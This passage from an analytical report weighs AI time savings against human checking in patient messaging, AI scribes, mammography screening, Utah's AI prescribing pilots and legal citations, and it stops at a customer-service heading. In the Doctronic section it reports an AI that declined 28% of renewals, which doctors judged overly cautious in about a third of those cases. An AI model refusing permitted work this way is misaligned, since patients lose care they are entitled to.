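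Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty AI drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to address it adequately.

Comparing these figures helps separate skipped checks from failed ones. If both ranges describe individual drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those edited replies as checked.

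The doctors seem to have trusted the drafts too much. Three quarters of them considered the drafts safe, although 22% of the replies they had just seen contained an error. But Biro and colleagues didn't have a group write replies without AI, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made on their own. The doctors also knew that no patient was waiting for the answer, which may have made them less careful than usual.

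Doctors seem to edit more in real clinics than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in clinics used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Choosing which drafts to use is also a form of checking, which the simulation could capture only partly.

### Time spent on replies

Checking appears to use up most of the time that drafted replies could save. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* timed 10,679 replies by physicians with and without drafts. Among the first group to get drafts, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Reply time fell from 70 to 60 seconds in the next period, then rose to 65. Among physicians who never got drafts, reading time rose from 21 to 23 seconds over the study. *A systematic review of early evidence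 on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the same study found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in reply time.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the AI's draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they used it but spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. However, TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, but warned that reviewing and editing could offset it in the long run.

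Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) suggests that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and compared AI-generated replies with the real ones. This comparison can show how much a draft needs changing, but it is a less direct measure of editing time than timing doctors as they work.

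The field results are hard to reconcile with the simulation if doctors checked equally little in both. Sending drafts unread should have saved a lot of time, so the small savings suggest that many doctors in the field studies did read them, although they may still have missed errors.

### Harm to patients

Very little is known about harm to patients. The UCLA trial recorded one mild safety event. Atiku and colleagues found little research connecting speech recognition accuracy with patient safety. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), by the same three researchers, draws on clinicians' accounts from Reddit. The clinicians described invented content, omissions and misattributed statements, and said time pressure and awkward software affected whether they caught these errors. Their accounts show how an error could reach a patient, but they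 don't measure how often that happens.

The UCLA trial was also too small to settle the question. Its physicians used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits. If a scribe's error seriously harmed a patient in one of every 10,000 visits, only one or two cases would be expected in the trial, and these might have been discovered at another clinic after the two months ended.

Privacy rules make an audit even harder. The Swedish scribe doesn't store audio, and the one in the Danish study deleted the audio immediately and the transcript within 24 hours. This protects patients, but once the records are gone, nobody can check the note against what the patient said. Researchers would need some patients' permission to keep recordings, including patients whose doctors write their own notes.

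Longer notes are another possible drawback. O'Kane and colleagues found that notes often grew as the time spent writing them fell. Every later reader then has more text to read.

The savings per document are so small that even rare errors matter. Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note in the UCLA trial, and drafted replies saved about 20 seconds each at New York University. If AI led to one extra error getting past review per thousand documents, the savings would be gone once that error took up about six hours of everyone's time combined. A wrong pronoun takes far less time than that, while a missing allergy that puts someone in hospital takes far more, and no study here has counted how many of each end up in signed notes.

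## Cancer screening and prescribing with fewer human checks

Researchers in Sweden tested what happens when radiologists stop giving most breast scans a second reading. They counted both the readings saved and the cancers that screening missed, an kind of audit that the trials of AI scribes lacked. Utah is also openly removing human checks from some prescriptions, but it measures much less of what happens afterward.

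### Two readers for every scan

Screening programmes use mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to look for cancer in women without symptoms. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases. European guidelines recommend this double reading so that screening misses fewer cancers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

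*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from Germany's programme, where screening with two readers found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. An AI-supported method therefore doesn't have to find every cancer to do as well as two readers.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either this method or standard double reading.

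*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard double-reading group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the workload was 44% lower with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader. Dropping one of two readings for 90% of scans would cut the total by 45%, so the missing second reader accounts for nearly all of the saving.

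The 44% figure counts readings without measuring how long each one took. Radiologists might spend longer on areas the software has marked, or less time on scans with low scores. Extra follow-up work can't have used up much of the saving, though. Radiologists in the AI group called back 44 more women for further tests and found 41 more cancers. They saved about 840 readings for each additional woman called back, or 14 hours if a reading takes a minute.

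*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The rates of cancers found at screening come from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
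| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancers that surfaced later were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and it passed narrowly. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the false alarm rate was the same in both groups.

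### Why cancers between screenings are the right measure

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that is discovered before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are the errors that escape a screening programme, and they are harmful because they generally have a poorer prognosis than cancers found at screening (Medical Xpress, *First randomized trial finds AI-supported mammography screening is safe*, 2023). Unlike faults in code, they come to light however carelessly people looked for them, because a woman with a growing tumour will eventually notice a lump and see a doctor.

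The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable guide. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced in the following two years. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding those sooner may help. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

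Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure, because no reader could have caught the ones that were too small to see at screening or hadn't developed yet. These cancers appear in both groups and make a real difference between the methods harder to detect.

In these results, nine in ten scans had one less human check, with no measurable harm to the women. Almost all the time saved came from dropping human readings, but the share due to skipped checking, as defined earlier, is zero because the assisted work already let through no more errors than the unaided work. There is also no evidence that the saving shifted risk to the women. That should have made interval cancers more common, but the best estimate is that they became slightly less common.

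At the upper end of the confidence interval, interval cancers would have risen by 18%, or 0.32 per 1,000 women, with about 920 readings saved per 1,000 women. Each additional interval cancer would then correspond to about 2,900 saved readings, or 48 hours of a radiologist's time at a minute each. Hardly anyone would accept a late cancer diagnosis to save that much time. The trial results make this increase unlikely, but ruling it out would have required many more women, since the two groups together had only about 175 interval cancers.

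### Where the result might not hold

A clinic that switched to single reading without the software might not get the same result. The software also helped radiologists in the AI group find cancers, and the trial can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of dropping the second reader. Perhaps a single reader would have missed more cancers without the software, and its help made up for that.

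A software update can change which women get two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. This update would have sent more of those cancers to two readers, but a hospital would have to check the effect of each update. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, one person would have read the scans of the other 55%, and if a low score had made that person less attentive, there would have been no second reader to compensate.

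Programmes also differ in how many readers they use and how often they screen. Korea's national programme already uses one reader, so AI can't remove a second. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists there found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, a gain in quality that doesn't come from dropping a reading. Sweden invites most women every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A missed cancer has longer to grow in programmes where women wait three years than it does in Sweden.

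Other programmes have had good results with different arrangements. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and screening found 4% more cancers (95% interval from no change to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). In Denmark, the reading workload fell by a third after AI was introduced, while detection rose and false positives dropped from 2.39% to 1.63%. The systematic review pools three of the prospective studies but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies addressed different questions. None of these figures counts interval cancers, so MASAI remains the best evidence on missed cancers.

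### Acne prescriptions without a doctor's approval

In a more radical test, Utah is letting an AI issue new prescriptions by itself. Adults with mild or moderate acne use an app from the company Nolla Health to fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The rules bar it from treating severe acne or anyone who is pregnant.

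The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the state removes the human check in three stages. In the first, two doctors independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In the third, doctors review a sample of at least 10% a month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a disagreement. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Press accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample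 as weekly instead of monthly.

Delaying a check until after the prescription is issued already removes most of its protection for the individual patient, who may have used the cream for several days before a doctor reviews the case. The review can still protect later patients if somebody corrects the system.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can exclude

As with clean audits, finding no errors in n cases rules out error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from Legion Health renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, has larger stages. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, doctors approve the AI's first 250 renewals in advance and review the next 1,000 afterwards.

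| Clean cases | Error rates excluded | Stage of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3.0% | Acne, approval in advance |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | Psychiatric renewals, approval in advance |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | Acne, review afterwards |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | Psychiatric renewals, review afterwards |

Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose the two doctors together spend ten minutes on each prescription and catch every mistake. If 3% of prescriptions are wrong, dropping the review saves time overall as long as each error takes up less than about five and a half hours of the patient's time. An irritated face might well take up less than that. At an error rate of 0.6%, the limit is about 28 hours. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for a pimple, the loss would be far greater, and even 500 cases without such an error can't show that it happens to fewer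 than 1 in 200 patients.

The acne pilot also allows some disagreement. It requires 95% agreement, so the doctors may disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. The Legion pilot requires more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. The stricter requirement seems sensible, since a wrong decision about an antidepressant can do more harm than a wrong cream.

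Doctors' agreement with an AI also doesn't prove that the AI is right, and the agreement rate depends on how it is counted. Utah's first prescribing pilot, run with the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The first figure would miss the acne pilot's 95% target, and the second would meet it. The state had started an independent review of these data, which is a good idea because the reviewing doctors work for the company.

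The doctors' disagreements also show that a check can have drawbacks for patients. The AI declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions and referred them to a doctor, who found it overly cautious in 31% of those cases. A system can reach a low error rate by referring everything slightly unusual to a doctor, which is safe but saves less work.

A clean record is also evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed prescriptions in total to leave the first stage, but the state now requires 250 in each group of drugs. This is an improvement, because 250 flawless renewals of blood pressure pills would be little evidence about antidepressant renewals. Similarly, an acne pilot whose first 100 patients are mostly young adults with typical acne provides little evidence about older patients with unusual rashes.

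Monthly sampling is a much weaker check than the stages before it. Suppose the acne app prescribes to 1,000 patients a month and 1% of its prescriptions are wrong. Ten patients a month would receive a wrong prescription, but doctors reviewing 100 prescriptions a month would find no errors in more than one month out of three. The separate review of side effects would catch some of those cases, but only if the patients reported them.

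The pilots can't show whether AI prescribes better or worse than doctors do, because they have no comparison group of patients who get prescriptions in the ordinary way. Utah's Office of AI Policy said in an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still authorising every renewal then, so the absence of reported incidents was evidence about the AI and the doctors together. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

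Utah makes the companies carry some of the risk. They must have insurance that covers the AI's errors or set aside their own money to cover them, and they can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. These rules are close to what Catalini and colleagues recommend for firms that deploy unverified work. If a severe adverse event occurs in the acne pilot, doctors go back to approving every prescription.

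### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

Going back to full human review works only if doctors can still do the job well without AI. The best-known evidence on whether they can comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI software highlights possible growths in the video so that the doctor misses fewer of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

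Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how such doctors perform when they work without the software again. Four centres in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

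If AI caused this fall, the effect is large, because doctors missed growths in about one in five of the patients whose growths they would previously have found. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed, even though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors who had AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Since AI normally raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

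Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but made less effort because they had grown used to a machine pointing things out. Reduced effort would be easier to reverse than lost skill, although a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it doesn't cover trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

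The Swedish radiologists still read every scan themselves, which should keep them in practice, but they could see the software's score and marks. Nobody has tested how well they would read without the software's output after several years of using it. A screening programme could test this cheaply by hiding the output on a small random share of scans and tracking how many cancers the first reader finds. A second radiologist would also read those scans so that no woman loses protection.

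## Legal work and errors that reach the court

A lawyer who files an argument in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it rests on existing law. Few other office jobs have such an explicit duty to check, and the opposing side has an incentive to look for mistakes. Law is therefore a good field for asking how much of the time AI saves would remain if people did all the checking they should.

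### What a lawyer has to check

Lawyers support their claims by citing authorities, such as statutes and earlier court decisions. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that a citation supports a claim only if the source exists, backs the claim, applies to the situation, is still current and has the legal weight the writer gives it. Their example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An AI that says yes can cite a real federal rule with a 30-day deadline, but the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who trusted the AI on day 40 would give up an appeal they could still file.

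Some of these checks take much longer than others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a database lookup can reveal an invented case, and a citator, which records how later courts treated a decision, can reveal one that a court has overturned. Someone has to read a real case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the client's case can spot a concession that needlessly hurts the client. A lawyer who says they checked the citations may have only looked them up in a database.

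Omissions are even harder to catch, as they are in clinical notes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

### The verification-value paradox

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasons are that AI has no grasp of whether its statements are true, that users can't see how it reached them, and that lawyers owe the court honesty. He calls the claim a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and he has no measurements of how long the checking takes.

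A duty to check everything limits the time AI can save, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate the saving. Suppose a brief takes ten hours without AI, four for finding and reading cases and six for writing. If AI drafts it and the lawyer spends four hours reading every cited case and one hour editing, the brief takes five hours, half as long. The saving disappears only if checking the draft takes about as long as preparing the brief without AI, for instance because the lawyer has to search again for cases the AI missed and rewrite the argument around them.

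*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos. It adds that many litigators reuse old citations without reading the cases, so AI has exposed an existing lack of checking. The first objection is right that only additional checking reduces the time saved. The second also matters for any measurement, though the critique offers no data for it. If lawyers never read the cases in their old briefs but have to read every case in an AI draft, comparing the two will make AI look slower than it is, because only the AI draft was carefully checked.

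A reader replied in the comments that checking an AI's citations is a different job, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist. Cases from a textbook or legal database don't cause this problem. The amount of checking needed may also be growing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than older ones, and that these cases are less well known and so harder to verify.

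According to Williams, a 2024 American Bar Association opinion lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. That is sensible, but hardly anyone has the test results, and trying a tool on a handful of short documents can't replace them. Without such evidence, lawyers must either check everything or accept a risk of unknown size. Law firms often respond with a written policy, which may not help much. Williams describes a case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's policy required independent verification.

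The paradox is most convincing for legal research, where a missing precedent can lose the case and finding it means redoing the research. It is much weaker for tasks where the lawyer can check the output against a document they already have. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which involve little checking, from core legal work, which involves a lot.

### Experiments with law students

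The experiments on AI and legal work have mostly used law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 of them drafting assignments, with or without GPT-4. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as a large gain in efficiency with little or no change in quality. This is evidence against the strong form of the paradox, at least for drafting, but a grade for a whole document doesn't establish that its citations are accurate.

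Schwarcz and other colleagues also checked for invented material in a 2025 trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Students did six legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the work and kept the efficiency gains. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students without AI, but those who used o1-preview handed in more. A measure of speed and general quality would have missed this difference. Both tools are now old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

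Nielsen and colleagues tested two ways of helping 206 law students with legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. According to Worledge and colleagues, AI highlighting in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One likely reason is that highlights direct readers to the original words, so they can check as they read. To check a summary, they have to search the complaint for each statement.

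In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) describe a prototype meant to make summaries of witness testimony easier to check against transcripts, which often run to hundreds of pages. It links each fact in a summary to the transcript lines that support it and lists important facts that the summary left out. If it works, the list would help people find omissions that they couldn't detect by reading the summary alone. But an AI produces the list and can itself leave facts out, and Farzi and colleagues haven't yet timed anyone using the prototype.

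### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues studied the check that court staff must make before a court grants a default judgment in a debt case. A court can grant one when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit, and it may let the creditor take part of the defendant's wages. Staff must first verify that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. A case has about 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen requirements. The researchers estimate from the court's caseload and staffing that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

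To find out what these reviews miss, law students trained as research assistants audited 188 cases in which companies that buy debts had won a default judgment. At least three students examined each case independently, and the majority view determined the finding. In 4% of cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

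The unaided check seems to have stopped almost nothing. About half of the audited cases were drawn from a sample of requests that could have included refusals. The court had granted every request in that sample, including six with major defects.

More careful checking would probably be worth the time even without AI. The research assistants spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case, ten minutes more than the court's attorneys did. If an extra ten minutes caught the major defects in 4% of cases, the court would spend just over four hours for each wrongful judgment it prevented. Someone who loses wages over a debt that a company had no right to collect loses far more than that. One reviewer wouldn't catch every defect that three did, but the conclusion would hold even if that reviewer caught only half.

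### Recommendations with quoted evidence

The researchers then built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to examine seven main requirements. For each one, it retrieves the relevant pages, copies out the quotes and tables that matter, and looks them up in the original files. It discards any quote it can't find there. It then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied and gives a short explanation. Links let the reviewer open each quoted passage, highlighted on the original page.

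For the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups, which determined which half of the reviews included the assistant's recommendations. Students had ten minutes per case to decide on every requirement, but when they had recommendations, they could accept one without opening the evidence.

Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. They were also 6.0% more accurate, with accuracy rising from roughly 88% to 94%. The largest gains came on requirements where the reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. For the date of the last payment, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% and the time fell by 34%. Accuracy hardly changed when the reviewer only had to compare two amounts in known places.

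The assisted work had fewer errors, so none of the time saved here came from skipped checking as the formula defines it. The assistant made the evidence quicker to find, and, as in Lijo's model, easier checking can improve quality as well as speed.

However, some of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid requests, which doesn't protect defendants. Eleven of the reviewed cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students rejected 73% of these without the assistant and 82% with it, a difference of one case. The evidence is stronger for the 18 cases with defects that should have reduced the amount, where the share students caught rose from 61% to 94%.

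Even the students without AI did far better than the court, which had let all of these defects through. The students had a checklist, recent training and more time than the court's attorneys. A checklist and a few more minutes per case might therefore give a court some of the assistant's benefit. The trial doesn't show how much, because it had no group that worked under the court's usual conditions. If staff kept spending four minutes per case, the assistant's main benefit would be fewer errors, with no time saved.

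### Whether students relied on the assistant too much

To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the assistant's wrong recommendations. Students with the assistant corrected most of them, but students without it tended to get slightly more of the same decisions right. This suggests that wrong recommendations sometimes caused mistakes that students would otherwise have avoided. The numbers for each requirement are small, though the pattern appeared across several. Correct recommendations prevented more mistakes than wrong ones caused, so overall accuracy still rose.

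The published figures, averaged over the seven requirements, show that unaided students were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and students with the assistant 93.7%. Students therefore added only about one percentage point to the assistant's own accuracy, and that difference isn't statistically significant.

That point may still be worth having. Review takes a little over four minutes of a student's time per case and prevents about 0.07 errors, or roughly one error per hour. That hour is worthwhile if the error would lead to a wrongful judgment, but not if it concerns a debtor's old address. A court could have people review only the requirements where they help most, but it would need many more cases to identify those requirements.

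The trial lasted one session, and people may check less after weeks of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should show whether this happens.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The most quoted error rates for commercial legal research tools, 17% to 33%, come from a study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. The study first appeared in 2024, and the products it tested have changed a great deal since.

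Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. With the best combination of search method and AI model, 20% of answers about European data protection law and 8% of answers about a national civil code contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. For the worst systems, the figure was nearly half. These are research systems built on GPT-5 and older models, so the results don't measure the error rate of any product that law firms buy today.

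The best system's answers about data protection contained 18 claims on average, of which only 1.5% lacked support. A lawyer would find nearly every sentence correct, yet one answer in five contained an unsupported claim. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and the researchers also counted contradicted claims separately. Those counts are hard to interpret because, for the civil code, they report contradicted claims in 16.6% of the best system's answers but unsupported or contradicted claims in only 8.3%. The first figure can't exceed the second if both follow the paper's definitions.

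Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, write the same 92 legal documents. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with the best version from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one bad citation. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one bad one 22% of the time at an error rate of 1.23%, and 74% of the time at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, which would lower both figures. Still, a lawyer who checks five of the 20 citations and finds them correct has little reason to trust the rest. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a long run of correct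 text can make a lawyer relax just before an invented case appears.

Software can take over some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, and a lawyer would have to look into each one.

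The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made unaided in briefs filed before 2022. These were typing errors rather than invented cases.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known errors to reach the courts are citations of cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a federal judge in New York sanctioned the lawyers. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100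 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But at the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. If the quarterly figures are based on the date of each case, he has since found more than 200 older ones, and he will probably add some to the recent quarters too.

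These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted or how many of those contain invented material. Charlotin's database contains only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. He notes that it also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

A count of the filings in which courts wrote about invented material can't show on its own whether such errors are rare or common. If people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in a quarter and courts wrote about invented material in 400 of them, the apparent error rate would be 0.4%. If courts noticed and wrote about only one bad filing in ten, the true rate would be 4%. If people had filed a million such documents, both rates would be ten times lower.

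There is a little evidence about how many court filings use AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If AI use was still growing while the number of bad filings fell, the error rate among filings that used AI fell faster than the count. But detectors make mistakes, and complaints usually cite far fewer cases than briefs that argue points of law.

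The count could also fall because errors have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often involves false quotes or false statements of law. A clerk who looks up the citation will find a real case and may not check further.

Even a perfect count of AI errors wouldn't give the excess escaped errors, δ, because nobody has counted how often lawyers without AI misquote a case or cite one that doesn't support their argument. Measuring that would take a blind audit of a random sample of filings, with auditors reading every cited case.

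### Who pays for an unchecked citation

When lawyers file citations they haven't checked, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to check them instead. Liu and colleagues quote courts that call the result an "enormous waste of judicial resources". The opposing lawyer's client may have to pay for hours spent searching for a case that doesn't exist, and the careless lawyer's client may lose the argument.

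Sanctions shift some of this burden back to the person who skipped the check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still verify AI drafts because the penalty for being caught outweighs the effort of checking. The 800 decisions involving lawyers show that sanctions don't deter everyone. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer who promised a court that he wouldn't cite invented cases again, then did. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026. Lawyers who check their drafts because they fear sanctions don't appear in the database, so it can't show how many there are.

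Sanctions are also uncertain. Restrepo and colleagues note that judges have punished lawyers for numerous or serious errors and for evasive answers, but have sometimes imposed no sanction when they found no bad faith. In *Mata*, the court faulted the lawyers most for continuing to vouch for the invented cases after it had questioned them.

Lawyers have given more than one explanation for skipping checks. Some of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases, or had thought of it as a legal database. If they were telling the truth, they trusted it too much. Others have told courts that they didn't have time to check, according to Liu and colleagues. A warning about error rates might help the first group but would do little for the second.

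People without a lawyer often can't do the checks. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search, and the free ones are incomplete. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal problems. Most didn't mention any verification, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. Even a user who confirms that a case exists may not be able to tell whether it applies to them.

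An opponent's lawyer is a useful last check on a bad filing, but many people don't have a lawyer. In the Los Angeles debt cases, 94% of defendants never respond, so nobody on their side reads the creditor's papers. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits. If they do and the court's staff doesn't grow, each case will get less than four minutes.

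## Customer service and errors that reach the customer

Companies use AI in customer service in two ways. Some have it suggest replies that an employee can send, edit or ignore. Others let it answer customers directly. No employee reads those answers first, so only the customer can check them, and customers usually ask because they don't know the answer.

### Suggested replies at a software company

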